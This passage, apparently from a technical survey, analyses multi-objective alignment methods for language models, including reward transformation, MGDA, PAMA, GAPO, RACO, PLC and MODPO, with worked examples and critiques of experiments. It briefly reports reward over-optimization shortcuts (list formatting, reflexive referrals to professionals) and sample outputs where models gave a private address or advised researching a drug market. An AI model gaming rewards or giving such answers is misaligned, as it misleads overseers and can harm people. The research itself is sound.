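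The measure of success, which counts responses that are good on both objectives, favors the transformed reward because the rule targets such responses. A developer who cares about average rewards might see a smaller benefit. The evidence on over-optimization depends less on the choice of measure, because the transformation also helped when Wang and colleagues trained on helpfulness or harmlessness alone. It reduced the use of shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

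The reference rewards replace the weights in balancing the objectives. A lower reference for one objective makes its reward level off sooner, which shifts training toward the other. The references also have to fit each prompt. In a test on helpfulness, a constant reference of zero did worse than the untransformed reward. To set a reference for each prompt, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt and trained models to predict the mean and spread of the rewards. In the PPO runs with both objectives, they set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile because the weighted sum had worked best with slightly more weight on helpfulness.

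## Combining gradients instead of rewards

A nonlinear rule still gives the optimizer a single quantity to improve. Gradient methods instead compute a gradient for each objective and combine them into one step.

### Conflicting gradients

The gradient of objective $k$ is $g_k = \nabla_\theta J_k$. A small step of size $\eta$ in a direction $v$ changes this objective by about $\eta\, g_k \cdot v$. Two gradients conflict if $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is negative, because a small step along either one then makes the other objective worse.

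Suppose a model has only two parameters and the gradients are $g_1 = (3, -1)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Their inner product is −4, so they conflict. A weighted sum with equal weights moves along their average, (1, 0), which raises the first objective at a rate of 3 and lowers the second at a rate of 1. A step along (0.2, 0.4) raises both objectives at a rate of 0.2.

The running example behaves the same way. The model has one adjustable score for each response, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At the reference model, the helpfulness gradient for responses A, B and C is (0.18, −0.16, −0.02), and the harmlessness gradient is (−0.16, 0.18, −0.02). These gradients are almost opposite, but following their average, (0.01, 0.01, −0.02), makes the vague answer C less likely and so improves both objectives. Following the average raises helpfulness only about 1% as fast as following the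 helpfulness gradient alone.

### The shortest combination

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, finds such a step by looking for the shortest weighted average of the gradients:

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\|\sum_k \alpha_k\, g_k\Big\|^2 \qquad \text{subject to } \alpha_k \ge 0,\ \ \sum_k \alpha_k = 1$$

Let Δ be the solution, and suppose it isn't zero. Moving slightly from Δ toward any $g_k$ gives another weighted average of the gradients, which can't be shorter than Δ. Therefore $\Delta \cdot g_k \ge \|\Delta\|^2 > 0$, so a small enough step along Δ raises every objective.

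If Δ is zero, the weighted gradients cancel. For any direction $v$, the weighted average of the rates $g_k \cdot v$ is then zero, so the rates can't all be positive. No direction improves every objective, so MGDA stops.

In the two-parameter example, putting weight α on $g_1$ gives the vector (4α − 1, 1 − 2α), with squared length 20α² − 12α + 2. The length is smallest at α = 0.3, which gives the direction (0.2, 0.4).

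### Pareto-stationary and Pareto-optimal

A policy is Pareto-stationary if, based on their gradients alone, no direction improves all objectives at once. Every Pareto-optimal policy meets this condition, but some dominated policies do too. In the running example, a policy that always gives C never samples a better response, so both gradients are zero and MGDA stops, even though the even mixture of A and B is better on both objectives.

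*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) describes a Pareto-stationary point as one where no objective can improve without another getting worse. That is the definition of Pareto optimality, which gradients alone can't establish.

The point where MGDA stops also depends on where it starts, and the developer doesn't choose the resulting trade-off. From the reference model, small steps lead to the even mixture, with average rewards of (0.5, 0.5). If the starting policy gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, its average rewards rise from (0.68, 0.28) to (0.70, 0.30).

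### The cost of large gradients

MGDA needs the inner product of every pair of gradients, which takes on the order of $n^2 d$ operations for $n$ objectives and $d$ parameters. With 10 objectives and 10 billion parameters, this is about a trillion operations per step. A modern graphics processor can do that in under a second, although He and Maghsudi call it infeasible. Memory is a more serious obstacle, because the ten gradients take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Each objective also needs its own backward pass through the network.

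Their method, PAMA, avoids separate gradients. For a single sampled response, every objective changes the same probability $\pi$, so the gradients differ only in the advantage $A_k$, here the response's score minus the expected score. This gives an upper bound on the quantity that MGDA minimizes:

$$\Big\|\sum_k \alpha_k\, g_k\Big\|^2 \;\le\; \Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Big)^2 \left\|\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right\|^2$$

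Only the first factor depends on the weights, so PAMA finds the weighted average of the advantages that is closest to zero. This average is zero if some advantages are positive and others negative, and equals the smallest advantage if all are positive. PAMA first replaces negative advantages with zero, so the average is always the smallest of the resulting values. In effect, PAMA reinforces a response only if it did better than expected on every objective.

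This can stop training too early. At the reference model in the running example, A's advantages are 0.53 and −0.47, B's are the reverse, and C's are both −0.07. Each response has at least one negative advantage, so PAMA makes no change, even though making C less likely would improve both objectives. He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point, but their derivation leaves out the average over responses. Without it, the weights can differ between responses, whereas Pareto stationarity requires a single set of weights that cancels the total gradients.

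He and Maghsudi compared PAMA with MORLHF and with an approximate version of MGDA. They trained the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 to write long, positive film reviews. Over eight runs, PAMA scored highest on both sentiment (2.32, against 1.62 for MORLHF and 1.47 for MGDA) and length (1.42, against 1.23 and 1.19). They also report that PAMA did best on humor and length with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL.

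In the Llama-2-7B experiment, the rewards were for harmlessness and length. PAMA had the highest harmlessness score, 0.44, against −0.13 for MORLHF and −0.28 for MGDA. But it had the lowest length score, 3.14, against 5.35 and 9.08, so none of the three models dominated another. The experiments on the two larger models used one random seed each. PAMA's clearest win was also on an easy test of trade-offs, because length and positive sentiment don't conflict much.

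### Rescaling the gradients

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that MGDA improves all objectives at the same rate whenever every gradient has a positive weight. They see this as a flaw because an objective with little room left to improve then slows improvement on the others. Short gradients also dominate the average. In the two-parameter example, the shorter gradient $g_2$ gets a weight of 0.7.

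Li and colleagues' method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length raised to a power $p$ and then solves the min-norm problem for the rescaled gradients. The step still improves every objective, but now in proportion to $\|g_k\|^p$. In the two-parameter example, the first objective improves 2.2 times as fast as the second with $p = 1$, and 5 times as fast with $p = 2$. To save memory, they compute the objectives' weights from only the last layer's gradients.

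With two objectives and $p = 1$, GAPO always gives each rescaled gradient a weight of one half, because both have length 1 and their shortest weighted average is the midpoint. An appendix formula for the update applies these weights to the original losses instead of the rescaled gradients. If the code follows that formula, this version of GAPO is close to ordinary training with equal weights.

Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the scores from the training reward models on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts:

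| Method | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| PPO on helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| PPO on harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 |
| Weighted sum with weights that adapt during training | 6.93 | 6.08 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 |

Both versions of GAPO dominate MGDA and the adaptive weighted sum. The version with $p = 1$ also did better than the one with $p = 2$ when GPT-4o judged the responses. The table has no weighted sum with fixed weights, which would have been the most useful comparison.

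A second version, P-GAPO, lets the developer choose a preference vector $w$ and updates the parameters along $\sum_k w_k\, g_k / \|g_k\|$. This update no longer guarantees that every objective improves. With weights of (0.8, 0.2) in the two-parameter example, the second objective gets worse.

With exact gradients, P-GAPO also wouldn't converge to most trade-offs on the front. Where two gradients point in opposite directions, the normalized gradients cancel only if the weights are equal. Weights of (0.6, 0.4) leave a step of length 0.2 toward the first objective, so training drifts toward that objective's own optimum. How far it drifts depends partly on when training ends. Noisy gradient estimates probably weaken the drift.

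Li and colleagues trained P-GAPO and MORLHF with helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. P-GAPO usually did better at 0.4 and 0.6, and MORLHF did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. Both methods produced Pareto fronts that dominated the one produced by interpolating between single-objective experts.

### Gradients of preference losses

Gradient methods also work without reward models. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, give each objective its own DPO loss and combine the gradients of these losses. Their method, RACO, adapts conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which starts from the weighted gradient and corrects it by a limited amount. If $g_k$ now denotes the direction that lowers loss $k$, the step is

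$$\Delta = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{G}{\|G\|}, \qquad g_0 = \sum_k w_k g_k, \quad G = \sum_k q_k g_k$$

CAGrad chooses the correction weights $q$ to maximize the improvement of the objective that improves least. The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction. In the two-parameter example with equal preference weights, all the correction goes to the second objective. With $c = 0.4$, the second objective still gets worse, but at a rate of 0.43 instead of 1. With $c = 0.8$, both objectives improve, at rates of 0.74 and 0.13.

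The correction can favor an objective that the developer considers minor, so RACO caps each correction weight $q_k$ at the preference weight $w_k$. With preference weights of (0.8, 0.2), the cap changes correction weights of (0.3, 0.7) to (0.3, 0.2), so most of the correction goes to the more important objective. The cap has no effect if all the correction goes to one objective, because the formula rescales $G$ to a fixed length.

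Chen and colleagues prove that RACO can converge only to points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. The correction is always shorter than $g_0$, so it can't cancel $g_0$, and small steps keep lowering the weighted loss until $g_0$ is zero. Ordinary training on the weighted loss stops under the same condition, so RACO solves the same problem, though it may converge faster or to a different stationary point. The proof assumes exact gradients, and Chen and colleagues say they have no such result for the small random batches used in training.

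The RACO experiments used Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B for summarizing Reddit posts, and Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of about 4 billion parameters for safety. The baselines were AMoPO, an earlier method that also needs no reward models, and a weighted sum of DPO losses. Each method was tested with five preference vectors, with weights from 0.2 to 0.8.

When the objectives were quality and brevity, the two preferences conflicted in 60% of the training pairs. RACO had the best front for both models, but the scores measure how strongly a model prefers the better of two existing summaries, so they are weak evidence of how well it writes its own. RACO also had the better front for quality and faithfulness, where two judge models scored newly generated summaries.

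On safety, GPT-5.1 compared responses and prioritized harmlessness. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO's win rate was between 53% and 77% in all eight comparisons. With equal weights, it ranged from 47% to 71% and was below 50% in three of the eight.

### Allowing temporary losses

A rule that improves every objective at each step can't cross a region where one of them must first get worse. Tan and colleagues argue that training often gets stuck for this reason, with a better policy on the other side of such a valley. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), reduces the penalty for doing badly on one objective when the others gain. For a response with advantages $A_k$, it computes a weighted sum $S_k$ of the advantages on all objectives except $k$, and multiplies $A_k$ by

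$$m_k = \begin{cases} 2\,\sigma(-S_k/\tau) & \text{if } A_k < 0 \text{ and } S_k \ge 0 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

PPO then trains on $\sum_k w_k m_k A_k$. Like PAMA, PLC changes the advantages and needs only one backward pass. At the reference model, the full answer A has advantages of 0.53 and −0.47. With equal weights and τ = 0.5, PLC multiplies the harmlessness advantage of −0.47 by 0.51, which raises A's combined advantage from 0.03 to 0.15.

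This leniency favors extreme responses over compromises. Suppose C scored (0.6, 0.6), which is better on both objectives than the even mixture of A and B. At the reference model, PLC gives A and B a combined advantage of 0.083 each and C only 0.067. Without a KL penalty, training therefore moves toward that mixture, whereas maximizing an equally weighted sum would lead to C.

Tan and colleagues prove that the leniency fades and training converges, but they assume that the advantages shrink to zero near the end. In an even mixture of A and B, the advantages stay at 0.5 and −0.5. The proof that PLC escapes from bad stationary points also assumes that the weighted objective curves upward in the escape direction.

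In the paper's experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3.2 rated responses for helpfulness and harmlessness on a scale from 0 to 10. PLC averaged 7.49 and GAPO 7.03. One of the two models trained on a single reward averaged 7.13, more than GAPO, so this average is a weak test of whether a method balances objectives. PLC also had the best fronts over six preference vectors, and its hypervolume on the BeaverTails dataset was about 32% higher than that of a model given target rewards in its prompt. The results were sensitive to τ. On humor and helpfulness, 0.5, a value listed in the paper's training settings, gave the lowest total of the five values tested.

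### Would a tuned weighted sum do as well?

MGDA and PAMA return one compromise per run and don't let the developer choose a different one. P-GAPO, RACO and PLC accept preference weights, but like MORLHF, they need a new run for each preference vector. None of these methods reduces the compute needed to produce a Pareto front, so their advantage has to come from better individual models.

Earlier studies of multi-task learning give reason to doubt that advantage, since they found that well-tuned weighted sums often match gradient methods. Proponents reply that weighted sums have problems that tuning doesn't fix. Li and colleagues cite the proof by Hu and colleagues that weighted sums can miss balanced trade-offs, but that proof concerns small linear networks. He and Maghsudi object that the choice of weights is subjective and greatly affects the result, which is a good reason to try several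 weights.

Chen and colleagues argue that a weighted loss favors some objectives at the expense of others "even under careful tuning", because there may be no direction that improves all of them. But if no such direction exists, a method that combines gradients can't find one either. As Tan and colleagues point out in defense of PLC, a temporary decline on an objective during training also doesn't necessarily make the final model worse.

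The experiments don't settle the matter, because none of them reports a thorough search over the weighted sum's settings:

| Method | Weighted-sum baseline |
|---|---|
| PAMA | One fixed set of weights, with values not stated |
| GAPO | Adaptive weights only |
| P-GAPO | Four preference vectors, with slightly better results than P-GAPO at two |
| RACO | Five preference vectors |
| PLC | Only as an ablation, with the leniency removed |

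The RACO comparison comes closest to a fair test, but Chen and colleagues tuned $c$ separately for different model families, from 0.4 to 0.8, and they report no similar tuning of the learning rate or β for the weighted loss in the main text. In the PLC ablation, the weighted sum leveled off at lower rewards, but a different learning rate or set of weights might have closed the gap.

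## Multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO)

MODPO trains toward the same policy as MORLHF, the $\pi_w$ that maximizes the weighted reward minus the KL penalty, but without reinforcement learning. Like DPO, it uses a classification loss on preference pairs. The pairs come from only one objective, and the other objectives enter the loss as learned rewards.

### Deriving the loss

Taking logarithms in the formula for $\pi_w$ and rearranging gives the weighted reward in terms of the optimal policy:

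$$w \cdot r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z_w(x)$$

This is the identity behind DPO, with the weighted reward in place of a single one. To apply DPO directly, a developer would need annotators to compare responses by weighted reward and repeat the comparisons for every preference vector. Annotators who judge one objective at a time don't provide such labels.

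Zhou and colleagues therefore pick one objective $k$ that has preference pairs and solve for its reward:

$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z_w(x) - \sum_{j \neq k} w_j\, r_j(x,y)\right]$$

Inserting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ on objective $k$. As in DPO, the term $\beta \log Z_w(x)$ cancels:

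$$P_k(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w_k}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} - \sum_{j \neq k} w_j \big(r_j(x,y_1) - r_j(x,y_2)\big)\right]\right)$$

The method would be impractical without this cancellation, because $Z_w$ is a sum over every possible response.

The true rewards on the other objectives are unknown, so learned rewards $\hat r_j$ take their place. Write $y^+$ for the response that annotators preferred on objective $k$ and $y^-$ for the other one. The loss over the dataset $\mathcal{D}_k$ of these pairs is

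$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_k}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta\, d_\theta - m}{w_k}\right)\right]$$

with

$$d_\theta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}, \qquad m = \sum_{j \neq k} w_j \big(\hat r_j(x,y^+) - \hat r_j(x,y^-)\big)$$

DPO minimizes $-\log \sigma(\beta d_\theta)$. MODPO subtracts the margin $m$ from $\beta d_\theta$ and divides the result by $w_k$ before applying the sigmoid. If objective $k$ has all the weight, then $m = 0$ and $w_k = 1$, and the loss is ordinary DPO.

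Both changes are needed because the language model's log-ratios represent the total weighted reward, while the labels compare responses on objective $k$ alone. Subtracting the margin removes the other objectives' contribution and leaves $w_k r_k$. Dividing by $w_k$ then recovers $r_k$ on the scale at which the annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

### The loss in the running example

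In this example, objective $k$ is helpfulness, β = 0.1, and annotators preferred the full answer A = (1, 0) to the refusal B = (0, 1). The true difference in helpfulness is 1, so if the derivation is right, the logit (the expression inside σ) should equal 1 at the optimal policy regardless of the weights.

| Weights (helpful, harmless) | $d$ at the optimum | $\beta d$ | Margin $m$ | Logit $(\beta d - m)/w_k$ |
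|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | −6 | −0.6 | −0.8 | 1 |

The second column comes from the closed form, in which $d$ is the difference between the weighted rewards of A and B, divided by β. With weights of (0.6, 0.4), $d$ is (0.6 − 0.4)/0.1 = 2.

Every row uses the same helpfulness labels, but the policies differ. Ordinary DPO, in the first row, makes A about 22,000 times as likely as B. With equal weights, the two are equally likely. With weights of (0.2, 0.8), B is about 400 times as likely as A, even though annotators prefer A on helpfulness 73% of the time.

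The margin produces this effect by changing how strongly each pair shifts the model during training. At equal weights, training starts with $d = 0$ and a logit of 1 for pairs where A is preferred, so their loss is already low and each shifts the model only weakly toward A. For the 27% of pairs where B is preferred, the logit is −1 and the shift toward B is 2.7 times as strong. These effects cancel on average, so the model keeps A and B equally likely.

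### Training a set of models

The procedure has two stages:

1. Train a reward model for each objective other than $k$, or reuse an existing one. This happens once.
2. For each preference vector, start from the reference model and minimize the loss on the pairs for objective $k$.

The second stage trains a separate language model for every preference vector, as MORLHF does. But each run is much simpler because the model does not generate responses during training and there is no value network to train. The pairs are also fixed, so the reward models need to score them only once for all preference vectors.

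MODPO's loss takes two more lines of code than DPO's. The margin doesn't require a learned reward. The reference code from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) includes a summarization example that balances human preferences against summary length, which a program can count.

### Small weights

The loss becomes hard to minimize when $w_k$ is close to zero, and it is undefined at zero. Suppose the weights in the running example are (0.01, 0.99). Before training, the logit is 99 for a pair that prefers A and −99 for a pair that prefers B. The loss on the second pair is about 99, and its gradient with respect to $d$ has magnitude $\beta / w_k$ = 10. In DPO with the same β, this gradient never exceeds 0.1.

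The optimum is unremarkable, at $d$ = −9.8. If the reward model overestimated the gap in harmlessness by 5%, $d$ would move only to −10.3. But the optimum is hard to reach with gradients up to 100 times as large as in DPO.

Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, ran into this problem when they trained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters with a weight of 0.01 on helpfulness and 0.99 on safety. The division by the small weight caused large gradient updates in their first runs, so they removed it. This stabilized training, but it also changed the target. Without the division, the loss is lowest when

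$$\beta d = \big(r_k(x,y^+) - r_k(x,y^-)\big) + m$$

so objective $k$ has a weight of 1 instead of $w_k$. Helpfulness then counts slightly more than safety, although Saha and colleagues describe their weights as "safety first". In the running example, the optimal $d$ would be 0.1 instead of −9.8, which makes the full answer and the refusal about equally likely. Their printed formula also multiplies the margin by β, which would reduce the influence of safety further if β is below 1.

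A weight of exactly zero on helpfulness is easier to handle, because the reward model for harmlessness can itself be a language model trained with DPO on harmlessness pairs, with β times its log-ratio as the reward. That language model is already the policy for this weight, so it can fill the missing end of the front. Zhou and colleagues did this in their safety experiments, and Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) did the same in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* when they reproduced the trade-off with one run per weight.

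### Which dataset supplies the pairs

In practice, the choice of $k$ determines which end of the front is hard to train, even though every objective with preference pairs leads to the same optimum in theory. Helpfulness pairs make training difficult when nearly all the weight is on harmlessness, and vice versa. With preference data for both, a developer could switch datasets halfway through the sweep and never divide by a weight below 0.5.

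The choice also determines which rewards depend on a separate model. The labels set the scale of $r_k$, but the margin takes its scale from the reward models. If the harmlessness scores in the running example were five times too large, equal weights would give $\beta d$ = 0.5 − 2.5 = −2. The optimal $d$ would be −20 instead of 0, and the model would almost always refuse. In MORLHF, this scale problem affects every reward.

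Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of MODPO on the safety task. The versions differed in which dataset trained the reward model and in whether the reward came from a language model's log-ratio or from a new output layer on the reference model. All three performed about equally well, and none dominated the others. This suggests that these choices matter little when both datasets contain good labels for the same responses, as they did here.

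If no objective has preference pairs, random labels can take their place. Annotators who chose by flipping a coin would reveal no difference between two responses, so their labels define a dummy objective with the same reward for every response. All the real objectives then go into the margin, and the dummy objective gets a weight of 1:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta d_\theta - w \cdot (\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-))\big)$$

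Since each response is equally likely to get the label $y^+$, the expected loss is lowest when the logit is zero, that is, when $\beta d$ equals the difference in weighted reward. With weights of (0.6, 0.4), this again gives $d$ = 2 for A and B. This version never divides by a small weight, so it should also avoid the large gradients described above. However, it needs a reward model for every objective, while the usual version learns one objective directly from the labels.

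### How far the equivalence goes

Zhou and colleagues say that MODPO is theoretically guaranteed to produce the same optimal solutions as MORLHF. One possible worry is that subtracting a margin restricts which rewards the language model can represent. They prove that it doesn't. For any reward $r$ and any function $g$, the policy that is optimal for $r + g$ satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - g(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

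and the last term doesn't affect preferences. So whatever the margin is, some policy reproduces the annotators' preferences exactly. If the margin uses the true rewards, $\pi_w$ is such a policy.

The guarantee holds under ideal conditions. The labels must follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reward differences in the margin must be correct, and the pairs must connect all possible responses, with enough labels to show how often annotators prefer each response. The network must be able to represent $\pi_w$, and training must find it. MORLHF must also reach its own optimum.

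A fixed dataset rarely covers all the responses that matter. Suppose the helpfulness pairs in the running example compare only A and B. The loss then depends only on the ratio between their probabilities, not on the probability of the vague answer C. At equal weights, a policy that gives C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each has the same loss as $\pi_w$. In MORLHF, the model would sample C during training, and C's lower weighted reward would make it less likely.

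This gap has practical consequences for methods based on DPO. According to the *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library, DPO typically separates two responses by making the dispreferred one less likely, not by making the preferred one more likely. Some of the lost probability may go to responses that no pair contains.

Another weakness is that MODPO relies on repeated labels that disagree. The equilibrium at $d = 0$ in the running example exists because 27% of the labels favor B. If the dataset has a single label for the pair and it favors A, the loss keeps falling as $d$ grows, for any weight above zero, so it has no minimum at a finite $d$. The margin then affects only how strongly the pair pushes the model toward A. Ordinary DPO has the same flaw. In a large dataset, opposing labels on similar prompts can partly compensate, but the trained model's trade-off may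 still depend on the length of training as well as the weights.

### The 2023 experiments

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on two tasks with 7-billion-parameter models. For safety alignment, they used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, with separate human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. For long-form question answering, they used QA-Feedback, the dataset Wu and colleagues used in their experiments on fine-grained rewards.

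| | Safety alignment | Long-form question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Alpaca, a Llama model trained to follow instructions | Llama, fine-tuned on QA-Feedback |
| Preference pairs | Helpfulness | Overall quality |
| Margin | Harmlessness | Relevance, factuality or completeness |
| Weight on the pairs' objective | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1 |
| β | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
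| GPU hours per model, MODPO | 4.0 | 9.4 |
| GPU hours per model, MORLHF | 13.8 | 34.0 |

On both tasks, the baselines included MORLHF with PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling by weighted reward. On the safety task, one additional baseline interpolated the parameters of separate DPO models, one trained for each objective, and another trained on a weighted sum of the two DPO losses.

The first safety experiment used synthetic feedback. Two public reward models trained on the full BeaverTails preference data relabeled the pairs and later scored the resulting language models. The evaluation therefore measured exactly the preferences that produced the labels, which isn't possible with human annotators.

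At β = 0.1, MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's, with a similar KL divergence from the reference model. At β = 0.5, MODPO's advantage was clearer, but its models had moved slightly further from the reference model, which may explain part of the gain. MODPO also did better than both DPO baselines at each value of β.

MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, while MORLHF did slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning has to discover good responses by sampling, and a refusal is easy to find.

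The second safety experiment used the human labels, with β = 0.1. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the reference model's for harmlessness. GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness because GPT-4's content policy prevented it from rating the helpfulness of answers to harmful requests. MODPO again had the better Pareto front.

Sample responses show the effect of intermediate weights. When asked for the Secretary of State's home address, the model with all its weight on helpfulness gave a supposed private address, the model with a helpfulness weight of 0.4 gave a public office address, and the model with a weight of 0.1 declined. The compromise was less sensible when the request was for help selling drugs. The model with a weight of 0.4 declined because it would be illegal, then advised the user to research the local drug market. In both examples, the model with a weight of 0.4 compromised within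 a single answer, as in response C.

For question answering, MODPO produced better Pareto fronts than MORLHF in all three pairings, with the largest gains for relevance and factuality. The reward models for these two objectives score each part of an answer as either +1 or −1, which may have made MORLHF's gradients noisier.

These results probably reflect the difficulty of PPO more than MODPO's accuracy. MORLHF was trained on the same reward models that produced the scores, which should have given it an advantage. If PPO had come close to its optimum, MODPO could hardly have beaten MORLHF at a similar KL divergence. Best-of-$n$ sampling scored well above the other baselines, but Zhou and colleagues left it out of the main comparison because it selects responses with the reward models used for evaluation. That is a fair reason, although it also applies to MORLHF to some extent.

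The fronts may also overstate the results of a typical run. Zhou and colleagues evaluated each model every tenth of an epoch and plotted only the results that lay on a front. One run of three epochs could therefore contribute up to 30 candidates, and choosing the best of many noisy measurements pushes a front outward. This affects both MODPO and MORLHF, but not necessarily by the same amount.

The saving in compute is easier to interpret. Zhou and colleagues report that MODPO needed less than a third of MORLHF's GPU hours on both tasks. For the six weights in the safety task, the total is about 24 GPU hours instead of 83.

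### More objectives and nonlinear margins

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge limitations, including the small number of objectives and their reliance on automatic evaluators rather than human ratings of the trained models. They also did not test multi-turn conversations or mathematical reasoning.

Two MODPO experiments used three objectives at once, with weights in steps of one third. The first combined relevance, factuality and completeness, using random labels because none of these objectives had preference pairs. A model can improve both factuality and completeness by copying the source passages, so the second experiment replaced completeness with overall preference. MODPO's fronts dominated MORLHF's in both experiments.

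Later evidence with more objectives is less favorable. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), a MODPO model trained for empathy and safety beat its base model on safety by 69.8% to 29.7%. Models trained on four or five therapeutic criteria plus safety scored between 51.8% and 53.7%, against 46.8% for the base model, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The paper's explanation is that adding objectives leaves less optimization pressure on each one. Any weighted sum has this effect if a new objective takes weight away from safety, so MORLHF might well have shown the same decline.

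The last limit they acknowledge is that MODPO assumes human preferences combine linearly. The derivation needs this assumption only for objective $k$. The proof that adding a margin loses no generality allows $g$ to be any function of the prompt and response, so a nonlinear function of the other rewards would work too. For instance, a developer could use Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid transformation in the margin, so that very high harmlessness scores add little extra to the total. Helpfulness must still contribute to the total in proportion to its reward. If the total were the product of helpfulness and harmlessness, $Z_w(x)$ would no longer cancel between the two responses, and the loss would contain a quantity that nobody can compute.

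## Other direct methods and conflicting preference labels

DPO loss weighting, the simplest way to use DPO with several objectives, computes a DPO loss for each objective and minimizes the weighted sum $\sum_k w_k \mathcal{L}_k$. Unlike MODPO, it needs no reward model and never divides by a small weight, but it trains toward a different policy.

### Averaging probabilities instead of rewards

Write $P_k$ for the probability that annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ on objective $k$, and $z$ for β times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, which is the reward difference that the language model implies. The expected loss on this pair is

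$$-\sum_k w_k \big[P_k \log \sigma(z) + (1 - P_k) \log (1 - \sigma(z))\big]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sigma(z) = \sum_k w_k P_k$$

Loss weighting therefore averages preference probabilities, whereas MORLHF and MODPO average rewards. Suppose one objective gives $y_1$ a reward 5 higher than the alternative's, and another gives it a reward 1 lower. The probabilities of preferring $y_1$ are then 0.993 and 0.269. With equal weights they average 0.631, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.54, whereas averaging the rewards gives a difference of 2.

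The two rules can rank the responses differently. With a weight of 0.25 on the first objective, the weighted reward favors $y_1$ by 0.5, but the averaged probability is 0.45, so loss weighting favors $y_2$. The rankings differ because a probability can't exceed 1. Once annotators almost always agree, a larger reward gap barely changes the probability, so a catastrophic answer counts little more than a clearly bad one. When the gaps are small, the two rules give nearly the same result. For responses A and B in the running example, weights of (0.6, 0.4) give a difference of 0.19 under loss weighting and 0.2 under the weighted reward.

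An average of Bradley-Terry probabilities also doesn't generally fit a Bradley-Terry model. When it doesn't, no single policy can match the average on every pair, and the result depends on which pairs the dataset contains. RACO, the gradient method by Chen and colleagues, starts from the same weighted loss, so it has the same target.

### What a conflicting pair teaches

Two objectives are in preference conflict on a pair of responses if a different response is better on each objective. For example, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict if response A is more helpful but response B is more harmless.

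Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, counted such pairs in two public datasets. In BeaverTails, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on 53.83% of pairs. HelpSteer, in which people rated responses on five qualities, has a conflict somewhere among three objectives on 11.86% of pairs and among all five on 17.94%. (Adding an objective can only create conflicts, so some increase is automatic.)

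They argue that the two DPO losses on a conflicting pair are exact opposites, but only the gradients point in opposite directions, and the sum of the losses still has a minimum. If each objective supplies one label, the minimum is at $z = \log(w_1/w_2)$, which is zero for equal weights. On a pair where the objectives agree, the loss is the same whatever the weights. So under loss weighting, the preference vector affects training only through the conflicting pairs.

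Li and colleagues trained models on equally large subsets of data with 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% conflicting pairs, using MODPO and DPO soups, which average the parameters of separate DPO models. More conflict lowered the fronts for both methods. At 90%, the DPO soups front fell almost to the scores of the model before preference training. But less conflict also made the fronts narrower, which puzzled Li and colleagues, who tentatively attribute it to less versatile data. A simpler explanation is that without conflicts, both objectives have identical labels. The separate DPO models are then the same apart from training noise, so averaging them can't produce a range of trade-offs.

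The experiment also doesn't show that deleting conflicting pairs would help. The subsets were the same size, so each extra conflicting pair replaced an agreeing one, and agreeing pairs train the model to improve on both objectives at once.

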